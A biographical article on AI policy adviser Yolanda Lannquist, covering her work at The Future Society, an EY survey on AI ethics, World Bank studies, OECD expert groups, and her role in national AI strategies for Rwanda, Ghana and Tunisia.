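# Yolanda Lannquist's Career in AI Policy

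## Education, earlier jobs and posts in AI policy

Yolanda Lannquist is an independent AI policy adviser who lives in San Francisco. She works on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people develop and use AI. From 2019 to 2024 she was Director of Global AI Governance at The Future Society (TFS), a nonprofit. From 2020 to 2025 she led the development of four national AI strategies in Africa, working with government ministries and GIZ, Germany's international development agency. These details come from *Yolanda Lannquist*, an undated profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. She sits on two OECD expert groups on AI. People usually supply the text of such profiles themselves, so the page is better evidence of how she describes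 her career than of exact dates.

TFS researches AI governance and advises governments and international bodies on it. The accounting firm EY calls it a "think-and-do tank" in *The Future Society* and lists policy research, consulting, seminars and summits, educational programmes and special projects among its activities. TFS also writes reports, comments on draft laws and runs conferences. The largest of these is the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law that TFS co-founded in 2019. According to InfluenceWatch, an online directory of nonprofits and advocacy groups, the 2022 meeting drew over 1,000 participants from 112 countries.

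A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims for AI and the measures to reach them. These might include training programmes, better access to data and computing power, research funding, ethical guidelines, and plans for using AI in health care or farming. A strategy is not a law, so it places no duties on companies or citizens by itself, and its effect depends on whether ministries later find the money and write the rules. Some countries use a different name, and Rwanda calls its strategy a policy. The Rwandan cabinet approved it on 20 April 2023, and The Future Society had helped to draft it, according to the organisation's staff page for Niki Iliadis. Outside advisers usually do the research, consultation and drafting, and the government decides what to adopt.

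### Education and first jobs

Lannquist studied economics and European studies at Columbia University and holds a Master in Public Policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. The OECD credits her with "Bachelors degrees" in the two subjects from Columbia, but an early staff biography, The Conference Board's *Yolanda Lannquist*, lists a single bachelor's degree covering both from Barnard College, a women's college affiliated with Columbia. The staff biography is more specific and was written much closer to her graduation, so she probably earned one degree in both subjects. She graduated as a member of Phi Beta Kappa, an American honour society for strong students in the liberal arts and sciences, and wrote her senior thesis on French labour and welfare reform in the 1970s and 1980s. Neither page lists a year for any of her degrees.

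The OECD lists three jobs from before her time in AI policy, also without dates. In one, she was a research analyst in human capital, meaning the skills and experience of a workforce, at The Conference Board in New York, a research organisation whose members are mostly large companies. The OECD describes her research there as global. The Conference Board has reports, articles and guides under her name. Its biography of her mentions her bachelor's degree and her thesis but no master's, so she almost certainly held this job before she finished at Harvard.

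Lannquist worked on digital trade and regulation at the US Embassy in Paris. This field includes questions such as when a company may move personal data across a border and which country's rules apply to an online service with customers in several countries. She had already studied France as a student. The OECD doesn't give her rank or say how long she stayed, so this may have been a staff post or a student placement.

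The job in Copenhagen was the only one of the three that dealt directly with AI. As a consultant there, she advised multinationals in the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, on innovation, market strategy and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. She therefore knew how companies decide what to do with the technology before she worked on how governments should respond to it. The consultancy and its clients are not named. The OECD introduces this job with the word "Prior" immediately after describing her degrees, so it is unclear whether she worked in Copenhagen before Harvard or only before TFS.

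### Entry into AI policy

TFS began in 2014 at the Harvard Kennedy School, where Lannquist earned her master's degree. The shared location is the only evidence that she joined TFS there. The OECD does not connect her degree with her job, and without a date for the degree, it is unclear whether she and TFS were at the school at the same time.

The school probably incubated TFS, as the podcast directory Digital Podcast says, since TFS later left to become an independent nonprofit. InfluenceWatch instead says that TFS itself started as "an incubator" at the school. Idealist, a jobs site for charities, lists TFS as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charitable organisations. InfluenceWatch names Nicolas Miailhe, a former visiting research fellow at the Kennedy School, as its founder and, in 2023, its president.

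Lannquist was an AI Policy Researcher at the AI Initiative, a programme within TFS, according to the Digital Podcast directory's undated blurb for an episode in which she appeared. The blurb is one of two sources for her early work at TFS. According to it, she researched policy to let AI benefit society broadly while limiting its risks. The risks listed are algorithmic bias, unfairness, breaches of privacy, weak cybersecurity, unsafe systems, and harm to employment and inclusion.

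The other source, *Digital Society Conference 2018* (2018), is the programme of a conference at ESMT Berlin, a business school. It lists "Yolanda Lannquist, AI Policy Researcher, The Future Society" on a panel about the private sector's role in AI governance, held on 11 December 2018. The introduction also names the AI Initiative of The Future Society among the speakers' institutions. She is the only speaker from The Future Society, so the blurb and the programme very probably describe the same post. She had therefore entered AI policy by the end of 2018.

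TFS was then a young organisation. Three months before the Berlin conference, it had published *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), based on a seven-month public consultation in five languages with some 2,200 participants. The report called for an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, in which scientists would regularly assess the evidence to give governments a shared set of facts. It also proposed a centre for applying AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, climate and other matters. It favoured international technical standards and suggested that governments explore whether some uses of AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons, needed treaties. In February 2018 TFS had held the first Global Governance of AI Roundtable in Dubai, in partnership with the government of the United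 Arab Emirates.

Much of Lannquist's later work fits this agenda, especially the interest in what AI could do for poorer countries. However, the executive summary does not name her, so it is evidence of her employer's work but not of her part in it.

### Titles at The Future Society

Two titles are on record, AI Policy Researcher in December 2018 and Director of Global AI Governance from 2019 to 2024. The OECD lists her at TFS only from 2019, possibly because its dates cover just the directorship and omit an earlier, more junior post. Alternatively, she may have risen in steps, with the profile applying her last title to the whole period, as short biographies often do. The date of her promotion is therefore uncertain, as is whether she held another title in between, such as head of research.

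A smaller discrepancy concerns what she did in Berlin. The Future Society published a photograph from the conference under a file name according to which she moderated the panel. ESMT's programme gives her no such role. But it names no moderator for that panel at all, and it puts her last in the list of speakers, the place where it puts the moderators of other panels. TFS is probably right. The others on the panel were:

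- Allan Dafoe, who directed the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had just given the keynote
- Philippe Baumard of the École Polytechnique in Paris
- Gosia Loj, who led work on global AI governance at the Big Innovation Centre
- Ludwig Siegele, whom the programme places at the German Federal Foreign Office

For a researcher whose title was still a junior one, this was senior company.

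TFS had revenue of $996,245 in 2020 and $755,388 in 2021, according to the tax returns that InfluenceWatch cites. An organisation with that much revenue has room for only a small staff, so the later title of director would have meant running projects and doing much of the work on them more than managing a department. Those projects were growing in number. TFS had begun working with EU policymakers on AI rules in 2018, it supported the governments of Ghana and Tunisia on AI policy in 2022, and in 2023 it turned more of its attention to federal and state policy in the United States.

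There is less evidence of whom Lannquist worked with than of where she worked. The clearest example is *How do we govern the complex intersection between AI and cybersecurity?*, an article on the OECD's AI site that she wrote with Jia Yuan Loke, Cyrus Hodes and the computer scientist Roman V. Yampolskiy. Miailhe was president of TFS during her directorship, and the organisation was so small that they almost certainly dealt with each other, but this does not show that they worked on a project together.

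### Positions since 2024

Lannquist left the directorship in 2024, and the OECD now lists her as an independent adviser whose clients are GIZ and TFS. The profile is undated, but it gives 2025 as the end of her work on the African strategies, so its current version dates from that year or later. She began that work while on the staff of TFS and was still leading it after she left.

The OECD describes her as "an appointed expert on AI at The Economist", but does not say when she was appointed or what the role involves. The phrase might refer to the newspaper or to another part of its parent company, which also sells research and runs events. Journalists are not usually described this way, and the wording alone is not enough to count her among the paper's writers. She was also a consultant to the World Bank on AI policy in developing countries. The OECD profile puts that work in the past tense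 but gives no dates, so it may have overlapped with her years at TFS.

In December 2026 the OECD still listed Lannquist as an independent adviser, with no new post. Niki Iliadis leads The Future Society's work on international AI governance, including its dealings with the OECD, the UN and UNESCO. The Future Society does not describe Iliadis as Lannquist's successor, and their job titles differ, though the subject is much the same. The organisation has also changed its priorities. It now campaigns for common reporting and early-warning systems for AI incidents, and helps governments, mainly those of middle powers, to write rules for the most powerful AI systems. In November 2026 it published advice on how governments could carry out the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which thirty countries and the European Union have endorsed.

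## Writing, speaking and advice on international AI governance

Lannquist is a named contributor to three works on AI governance from her years at TFS: a survey and a cybersecurity report, both from 2020, and a 2021 article for a Japanese journal. Each had several authors, and none identifies who wrote which part. TFS also did the research behind a World Bank study of national AI strategies. She very probably worked on the study too, but the evidence is indirect.

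### Companies and policymakers

EY's *Bridging AI's trust gaps* (2020), a joint project with TFS, compared what companies and policymakers saw as the main ethical issues in AI. Lannquist worked on it with three other TFS researchers, Sacha Alanoca, Adriana Bora and Arohi Jain, and three researchers from EY. Miailhe was one of the two executive sponsors.

The team ran an online survey of 71 policymakers and 284 companies in 55 countries in late 2019 and early 2020. The policymakers included legislators and regulators, as well as experts who influence policy. The questions covered 12 uses of AI, such as self-driving vehicles, recruitment and police surveillance, and 11 ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness and explainability (a person's right to understand how an AI system reached a decision). For each use they knew about, respondents ranked the five principles they considered most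 important. The team gave five points to a first choice, down to one point for a fifth, and averaged the scores.

Policymakers mostly agreed with one another. For facial recognition at airport, hotel and bank check-ins, they put fairness and privacy far ahead of everything else, while companies spread their points almost evenly. Companies ranked privacy first for seven of the 12 uses, compared with two for policymakers. They also put "safety and security" in their top three for ten uses, more than twice as often as policymakers. EY concluded that companies were focusing on matters already covered by existing laws, such as the EU's data protection law, and neglecting newer issues like fairness and explainability.

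The survey's design may explain some of this gap. The questionnaire used the word "cybersecurity" to explain "safety and security", and EY concedes that this may have attracted companies to a familiar subject. On average, only 25 policymakers answered about each use, compared with 92 companies. People who work on AI policy are also likely to agree with one another more than companies from many industries do, whatever the merits of their views.

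The two groups differed just as much over regulation and over each other's motives:

| Statement | Companies that agreed | Policymakers that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation is better than government regulation of AI | 59% | 24% |
| Companies invest in ethical AI even if it reduces profits | 59% | 21% |
| Companies use AI to benefit consumers and society | 72% | 44% |
| Regulators understand the complexities of AI and business | 69% | 11% |
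| Regulating AI is impossible because algorithms constantly evolve | 49% | 8% |

Companies had much more faith in regulators' understanding than policymakers did. The groups also disagreed about who would lead a framework that brought governments, companies and others together. Among companies, 38% expected the private sector to lead it, compared with 6% of policymakers. Two-thirds of policymakers expected an intergovernmental organisation to lead it.

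EY and TFS recommended a mix of government regulation, industry standards and companies' own codes of conduct. They wanted independent third parties to check compliance, and suggested a label for AI products similar to the Fairtrade mark. EY sells assurance services, so it stood to gain from this proposal. EY and TFS advised policymakers to consult industry and citizens, keep rules adaptable and coordinate across borders.

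The EU chose binding law over self-regulation when it adopted its AI Act in 2024, with The Future Society's support. Companies' understanding of the risks still seems to trail their use of the technology. In a later survey of senior executives by EY (2025), 76% of companies were using AI agents (which carry out tasks with little supervision) or planned to within a year, but only 56% were familiar with the risks. Its sample and questions differed from those of the earlier survey, so the two can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

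### Coordination between countries

The fullest statement of policy under Lannquist's name is "AI for Good and its Global Governance", which she wrote with Adriana Bora and Niki Iliadis for the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The English version is in *From AI Principles to Practice* (Ema, Gal et al., 2021), a special issue on international work in AI ethics edited by Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo. Lannquist's biography there, like the earlier EY survey, gives her title as Head of Research & Advisory. She was therefore not yet a director in early 2021, so the OECD's dates for her directorship must include earlier posts.

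Lannquist and her co-authors start from the idea that governments should weigh the benefits lost by not using AI against its ethical and safety risks. They give examples from medicine and disaster response, along with a TFS project that uses AI to check whether companies' reports on modern slavery comply with the law. Public bodies, companies and nonprofits had published more than 150 sets of AI principles since 2016, and Lannquist and her co-authors wanted to see these put into practice. Besides binding laws, they list technical standards, certification, training, risk assessments and audits as ways governments might control the risks.

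Because AI systems and their effects cross borders, the paper also calls for countries to coordinate through a global "regime complex", a term from international relations for a set of overlapping institutions that govern a subject without one body in charge. It would include the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a forum that Canada and France launched in June 2020 with 13 other founding members. The authors were recommending a body that their employer worked with, since TFS had led research for two of GPAI's working groups.

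The proposal is weakest on enforcement. It acknowledges that the OECD's AI principles are not legally binding, but does not explain what should happen when a country ignores them or when governments disagree. China, one of the two leading AI powers, was also not a member of GPAI. In 2024 GPAI merged its work with the OECD's, which reduced the number of overlapping bodies but gave neither organization the power to enforce anything.

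The most specific recommendations concern women in AI, a relevant subject for Japanese readers. According to the article, women made up 12% of the machine learning workforce worldwide and 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, and the pay gap in Japan's technology sector was 32%. The article urges Japanese leaders to bring more women into the field and urges conferences to review how they select papers. The reasons it gives are that Japan is short of AI specialists and that systems designed without women are more prone to bias.

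This argument about who designs AI is the clearest view on bias published under Lannquist's name. The article contains much less about safety, which appears as one of several risks to weigh against AI's benefits. It contains no position on job losses or on AI systems more capable than people.

Some of the article's wording comes as much from The Future Society (TFS) as from the three authors. The conclusion describes AI as "accentuating and accelerating the dynamics of an old cycle" in which technology and power reinforce each other, and TFS opens its summary of an earlier essay on the geopolitics of AI with almost the same sentence. The article is therefore good evidence of positions Lannquist was willing to sign, but weaker evidence that she originated the ideas.

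Her part in *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter in a handbook on AI and automation, is unconfirmed. The Future Society describes the chapter as its own work and names no individual author, so the views in it are TFS's. The chapter makes a similar argument to the Japanese article, with more emphasis on lawmakers' difficulty in keeping up with the technology. It also discusses employment, giving the example of driverless cars, which could reduce deaths but displace millions of jobs.

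The World Bank cites Lannquist as first author of the report *The Intersection and Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), and The Future Society names Roman Yampolskiy as a co-author. Her article on the OECD's site is probably a shorter version, since it has a similar title and shares authors with the report.

### AI strategies for developing countries

In the Japanese article, Lannquist and her co-authors argue that developing countries have "more to gain, more to lose" from AI. It could help them with urgent social and economic problems but also worsen the risks they already face. The article says that TFS was building on "our existing work" with the World Bank on national AI strategies to advise governments in the Global South. Given this and her own consultancy for the Bank, Lannquist very likely contributed to the study.

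The original plan was ambitious. In January 2020 the World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development* announced a report with TFS that would draw on 19 case studies. It would sort countries into three groups by the state of their digital economies, offer policy options for each group and include a tool with which governments could assess themselves. The Bank also set out six tasks for governments:

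- write a national strategy or roadmap with clear goals
- build AI capabilities, including the basics of a digital economy
- train and equip the government itself
- bring companies and other interested groups together
- create demand for AI
- make sure that people develop and use it safely and ethically

The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development in the Post-COVID-19 Era* (2021), the working paper that followed, reviewed 11 countries. TFS did research for it and wrote a background report. The researchers collected policy documents and interviewed experts and advisers between February 2019 and July 2020. They then placed each country's measures on a grid.

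One side of the grid had eight policy areas: research, talent, start-ups, ethical standards, access to data, AI in public services, AI in priority industries, and the government's ability to govern AI. The other had six kinds of tool: legal reform, public programmes, voluntary standards, partnerships, new research centres and funding. For Finland and the United Arab Emirates, which the paper examined most closely, each square showed whether the government was directing the work, enabling others to do it or doing nothing.

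Finland's government mostly took an enabling role. It consulted widely, announced €160 million for AI in 2018, and invited companies to write and share their own ethical guidelines instead of issuing rules for them. The United Arab Emirates took a much more top-down approach, appointing a minister of state for AI in 2017 and choosing priority sectors such as energy, transport and health care.

The grid makes gaps in a strategy easy to see, such as a plan to train specialists without funding. But it records what governments set out to do, not whether they succeeded, and the World Bank acknowledges that the researchers may have missed some policies. Finland and the United Arab Emirates are also rich countries with capable administrations, so their experience may not apply to poorer ones.

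A post on the OECD's AI site about the project, also titled *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development*, similarly questions how well governments with little capacity could direct their countries' AI development. It notes that markets drove much of the progress even in the early adopters. Egypt, Ghana and Kazakhstan had early strategies but may not have been putting resources into them. The self-assessment tool was not yet available.

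In its more recent *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank puts AI adoption first. It argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building huge general-purpose models, but that they need to adapt imported tools to local languages and institutions. This makes some of the eight policy areas, such as data and public services, look more urgent for a poor country than advanced research.

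The Bank also warned that these countries have only a narrow window to secure the economic gains (Fitzgerald, 2026, *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*). Lannquist and her co-authors had written of a "window of opportunity" five years earlier, but they didn't say when it would close, which makes the claim hard to test.

### Talks and teaching

There is much less record of what Lannquist has said in public. Digital Podcast's summary of her early interview lists the subjects she researched but not her opinions on them. The records of the 2018 Berlin panel list the participants but don't include what they said, so neither source is evidence of her views on company self-regulation.

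In November 2020 The Future Society (TFS) led a panel on geopolitics and AI at a French-German-Japanese symposium on "human-centric" AI. TFS mentions Lannquist in its account of the event, so she probably spoke or moderated. By early 2021 she was also directing AI policy courses at the Paris School of International Affairs, part of Sciences Po, and at IE University in Madrid, according to her biography in the Japanese special issue.

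### The OECD expert groups

The OECD lists Lannquist as a civil society member of its expert groups on AI Risk & Accountability and on AI Incidents. The first group deals with how organisations should identify and manage an AI system's risks, from design to daily use, and who should answer for any harm. The second works on common definitions and reporting methods for AI incidents, which are events where an AI system causes harm, such as by injuring someone, disrupting essential services or violating rights.

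Regulators need common definitions because they can't compare or add up cases that each country describes differently. In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can use the framework alongside their own laws, but it does not require companies to report anything.

The Future Society (TFS) went further in *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, published after Lannquist left its staff. The report argues that incidents are increasing quickly while international coordination falls behind. Lannquist's expert group membership and advisory role do not make her an author of the OECD's framework or the TFS report, respectively.

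## National AI strategies in Africa

The OECD credits Lannquist with leading four African strategies but does not name the countries. Two of them are Rwanda and Ghana, since her name appears in records of both projects. Tunisia is very probably another. TFS held consultations there as well as in Ghana, but her link to the Tunisian work is inferred from her OECD profile and her job at the time.

No source names the fourth country. It may be Kenya, whose strategy the EU and the German development ministry paid for through GIZ, according to BMZ Digital's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. But GIZ has supported AI policy in several countries, so its involvement alone does not show that Lannquist worked on Kenya's strategy.

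In Rwanda and Ghana, a ministry was in charge of the strategy, GIZ supported the work, and TFS supplied research and advice. Lannquist claims to have led "the development" of the strategies, but she most likely led only the advisers' share.

### Rwanda

Rwanda's project began in 2020. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), which regulates telecommunications and other services, engaged TFS to help develop a national AI strategy. GIZ ran the project through FAIR Forward, a programme that supports AI policy, skills and open data in partner countries in Africa and Asia. This account comes from a presentation Lannquist gave with Philip Gasaatura of TFS and Kim Schulte of FAIR Forward at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy.

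The session *IGF 2020 Pre-Event #27 National AI Strategies & AI for Sustainable Development* (2020) is the best evidence of Lannquist's part in the Rwanda project. She represented the project in public while it was under way, but the session does not show which parts of the later policy she wrote, if any. TFS also used the session to announce its new programme to advise governments on AI strategies.

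The session's description made the same "more to gain, more to lose" argument as the later Japanese article. A poor country can gain more from AI because its existing services are more limited. For example, software that helps a nurse read a scan matters more where there is no radiologist. Such a country can also lose more because a system trained on foreign data may make more mistakes about local people, and weak data protection leaves fewer ways to catch or correct them. TFS concluded that developing countries "cannot afford to lag behind".

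That conclusion doesn't follow from the first two points alone. If the losses are also larger, a poor country might do better to wait until richer ones have tested the tools and made them cheaper. TFS proposed planning safeguards and adoption together, through a national policy, ethical guidelines and a plan for carrying them out. Ethical principles would apply from the first draft to daily operation. This approach is reasonable if the government can enforce the safeguards, which is hard for a state with few specialists.

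#### Who shaped the policy

University College Dublin describes the policy as the product of consultations with local and global actors. Its examples are two state bodies, the ICT ministry and the Rwandan Space Agency, and two foreign organisations, TFS and FAIR Forward, which were also working on the policy. Other groups may well have taken part.

Several organisations have claimed or received credit for Rwanda's AI policy. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation says in *Artificial Intelligence Background* that it developed the policy with RURA, and lists GIZ, TFS and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda as supporters. The World Economic Forum, to which the centre belongs, calls the centre a "key contributor". The French Treasury, which has no stake in the matter, says that German development cooperation contributed to the drafting. The ministry's account is the safest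 guide because it separates the two bodies that developed the policy from the three that supported it.

#### Objectives and measures

The ministry's stated mission in *The National AI Policy* (2023) is to use AI to "power economic growth, improve quality of life" and make Rwanda a global innovator in responsible AI. The policy has five objectives:

- make Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab", a place where companies and researchers test AI for African conditions, and a champion of responsible AI
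- teach people the skills to build and use AI
- create an open, secure and trusted system for sharing data
- bring AI into public services
- speed up responsible use of AI by private companies

The measures fall under six priority areas, which largely match these objectives and add computing infrastructure and ethical guidelines. Like most countries, Rwanda wanted skilled workers and better public services, but its first objective, to serve as a test site, was unusual. Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, told reporters at the launch that the country wanted to be Africa's leading destination for experimenting with, developing and deploying trustworthy AI, allAfrica reported in June 2023.

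The policy recommended a Responsible AI Office to carry all this out, which the ministry was to set up internally during the first year. According to the OECD, the office would coordinate the other institutions, promote responsible AI in government and business, monitor progress and handle publicity. It could also represent Rwanda in international bodies such as UNESCO. The OECD entry also includes a yearly consultation forum.

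Putting the office inside the ministry gave it a minister's backing, without which a new body would struggle to get other departments to cooperate. But it also meant the ministry would be judging its own work.

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists earlier strategies from Mauritius in 2018 and Egypt in 2020, so Rwanda was not, in any ordinary sense, the first African country to design such a policy, although Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* calls it the first.

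#### What Rwanda has done since

Rwanda has carried out at least some of the institutional measures. By June 2024 RURA had drawn up ethical principles for AI. Victor Muvunyi, a senior ICT ministry official, said they required AI systems to benefit people, avoid harm and leave humans in control, according to allAfrica. CoinGeek's *Rwanda pushes for safe and responsible AI development* reported that the ministry had set up a national AI office to help companies use AI responsibly. This was probably the Responsible AI Office under another name, as the two have much the same purpose.

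In 2026 the cabinet created a National AI Agency to speed up AI development, adoption, governance and investment. The government presents the agency as a continuation of the 2023 policy, according to CAPMAD's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*. The decision shows that the policy still had political support three years later. It may also mean that ministers found the first office too small or too weak.

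The policy's effect on the economy is harder to see. The International Science Council (2026) describes Rwanda's AI sector as growing rapidly but still at an early stage. The United Nations Development Programme's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) found more start-ups using AI and more technical talent, but also gaps in talent, data, computing and finance. The policy had made talent, data and computing priorities in 2023. Start-ups have since multiplied in many countries, with and without a national strategy, so the increase in Rwanda cannot be credited entirely to the policy.

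### Tunisia

Tunisia had an AI "roadmap" by 2021. Under it, the industry ministry and GIZ started a project to turn typed Arabic documents into searchable text, according to the OECD. In February 2022 the ministers for technology, industry, the economy and higher education signed an agreement on a national AI strategy and a plan to carry it out. Managers' *La Tunisie prépare sa stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2022) reported that it covered open data, legal rules for personal data, and digital projects in health, education and the environment.

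TFS's consultations belong to this stage of preparation, though no document connects Lannquist by name with a Tunisian workshop or draft.

Sources disagree on whether Tunisia has adopted an AI strategy, and even the OECD's own publications conflict. The OECD's overview of AI governance in Africa lists Tunisia as having adopted one in 2022, but its *AI in Tunisia* shows only a collection of public-sector uses of AI under national policies. In November 2024 the communications minister, Sofiene Hemissi, was still announcing plans for a strategy, according to Noqta's *Tunisia Unveils New Digital Transformation and AI Strategy*. TRT World has since described a strategy for 2025–2030 as if it were in force, with tax incentives, supervised trials of new products, and government contracts to give local AI companies a steady market.

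Tunisia probably did not adopt a strategy in 2022. The strongest evidence is the minister's announcement, since a minister would be unlikely to promise a strategy that the government had adopted two years earlier, unless he meant a replacement. The OECD overview also dates Rwanda's policy to 2022, the year before the cabinet approved it, so the overview's dates may refer to drafts. Tunisia may have adopted a strategy since then, but TRT World gives no date of approval, and reporters can easily mistake a plan that officials have described in public for an adopted one.

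### Ghana

Lannquist's role is clearest in Ghana. The Future Society's *Cross-ministerial consultation workshop for Ghana's National AI Strategy* (2022) lists her first among four organisers of a workshop on 11 August 2022, where officials from several ministries reviewed the draft recommendations. The others were Derrydean Dadzie, Robert Okine and Nicolas Miailhe, The Future Society's founder. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, and GIZ's FAIR Forward were partners.

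The workshop was the third of four. At the first, in March 2022, a steering committee agreed on the strategy's mission and vision. The other three took place between May and October. The drafters also interviewed about 40 people from government, universities, companies and civil society. They used the interviews to list the strengths and weaknesses of AI in Ghana, and compared the country's position with strategies from abroad. People outside government could therefore influence this assessment, but the workshops that set the priorities were for public officials.

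#### From draft to launch

The resulting document covered 2023 to 2033. It was very probably a published draft rather than an adopted strategy, since Ghana was still preparing to send a draft to Parliament in July 2025, according to UNDP (2025). However, AGORA's *Ghana National AI Strategy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 1 October 2023, and the OECD's overview also counts it as adopted that year.

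Ghana's new government took office in January 2025 and reopened the text of the national AI strategy. That May, the communications ministry and the British High Commission held a consultation in Accra with officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. The Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST) coordinated the process, according to KNUST's *Ghana Advances National AI Strategy with Multi-Stakeholder Consultation*. KNUST expected the strategy to come out by June 2025. The final text is dated December, and President John Dramani Mahama launched it on 24 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President launched National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth*.

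Ghana's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) keeps much of the earlier work. In it, the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations thanks TFS for "leading policy analysis". One statement of the vision still begins "By 2033", although the new strategy runs to 2035. Some passages closely match the description of Lannquist's 2020 session on Rwanda, including the remark that much of AI's value "is yet to be tapped". A footnote in the health care section cites her 2021 TFS article on AI in African health care. The shared wording shows that TFS's text reached the final strategy, but only the footnote can be traced to Lannquist with certainty.

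The OECD dates her work on the African strategies to 2025, so she may have advised on the revision too. But the ministry does not name her in its acknowledgements, and KNUST had taken over coordination by then.

#### Money and targets

The 2023 draft proposed a Responsible AI Office, much like Rwanda's. The final strategy replaces it with an independent Responsible AI Authority, due within the first year, to coordinate the work and monitor progress. Its independence should make honest reporting easier than it would be for an office inside a ministry. But the strategy also calls for a National AI Office to oversee policy and coordinate ministries, which overlaps with the Authority's role.

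Ghana's government plans a National AI Fund of 5 billion cedis for 2025–2030, rising to 15 billion for 2030–2035. It wants AI to add 500 billion cedis to the economy by 2035 and hopes for ten Ghanaian AI companies worth over a billion dollars each. It also plans GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data, so that officials don't send confidential information to foreign systems.

Some of the targets are not credible. The strategy calls for energy capacity to grow by between half and one "order of magnitude" a year, or at least triple every year. At the lower rate, it would grow 10,000-fold in eight years. Computing power is supposed to grow by the same factor between 2027 and 2035. The same document reports that 4G mobile internet reaches 41% of people in rural areas and 88% in towns, and that electricity is often unreliable or too expensive. Nothing connects Lannquist with these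 targets, and the fund's dates suggest that at least some of the financial plans came after the 2022 consultations.

Little of the final strategy could have taken effect by December 2026, eight months after the launch. The government had started to address one weakness found in the diagnosis, officials' lack of understanding and political will, with a three-day AI course for ministers in July 2025. At the launch, it was unclear how the rest would be funded, an objection Kwami Ahiabenu raised that week in *Ghana's new AI Strategy* (2026).

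### Criticism and replies

One criticism of these strategies is that governments write them with too little say for the people they affect. ICTworks' *How African Governments Can Create Effective Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2025), which summarises an analysis of the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, warns that the current approach could produce policies that mainly serve large technology companies and political interests. This is a serious concern in Rwanda, which plans to become a test site, because the companies running the trials and the people taking part may want different things.

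The criticism holds on the question of public influence. Consultation gives people influence only if officials are willing to change the plan, and there is no public example of a measure that Rwanda dropped or rewrote because of objections. The government did hold consultations before the policy and planned a yearly forum afterwards, and Ingabire described the aim as "inclusive" development and better public services.

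Participants at a discussion in Washington in April 2026 complained that foreign governments and large technology companies often fund African AI strategies, and that the offices meant to carry them out are short of staff, according to Meridian International Center's *AI Horizons*. The complaint about funding applies to Lannquist's work, since Germany supported both the Rwandan and Ghanaian projects and an American nonprofit advised on them. Rwanda's and Ghana's descriptions of their Responsible AI bodies are nearly the same in places, which suggests that the advisers reused text from one country in the other. Reusing a sound design saves time but makes it harder to tell what each government chose for itself.

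Other critics object to governments publishing strategies before they have the foundations. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* asks whether this puts "the cart before the horse". Delali Agbenyegah argues in *Beyond Ghana's National AI Strategy Document* (2026) that infrastructure, data and people must come first in Ghana.

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on a twelve-point scale covering funding, institutions, laws and monitoring. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but few had attached a budget, laws or a way to check progress. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, ahead of all three countries linked to Lannquist. Countries earned points for having a budget or a monitoring system, so the scores measure readiness to act more than results.

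GIZ accepts much of this. It writes in *From Policy to Practice* that "new policies alone will not drive Africa's digital transformation", and emphasises institutions and trained staff. FAIR Forward has worked on this by bringing together officials from Ghana, India, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda to learn from one another. The group grew into the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, according to BMZ Digital's *Intelligent technology meets smart politics*, and helped produce GIZ's *AI Playbook* (2025), a practical guide for governments.

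Governments also have reasons to write the strategy first. The Global Center on AI Governance acknowledges that a separate AI strategy signals what a government intends to do. A ministry with an agreed plan can ask donors and the treasury for specific things, such as a data centre or a teacher-training course, and a country that waited for reliable electricity everywhere might wait for decades. But these reasons hold only if money and staff follow. So far they apply better to Rwanda, which has created institutions to carry out its policy, than to Ghana, whose fund and authority were still plans when Mahama launched the strategy.
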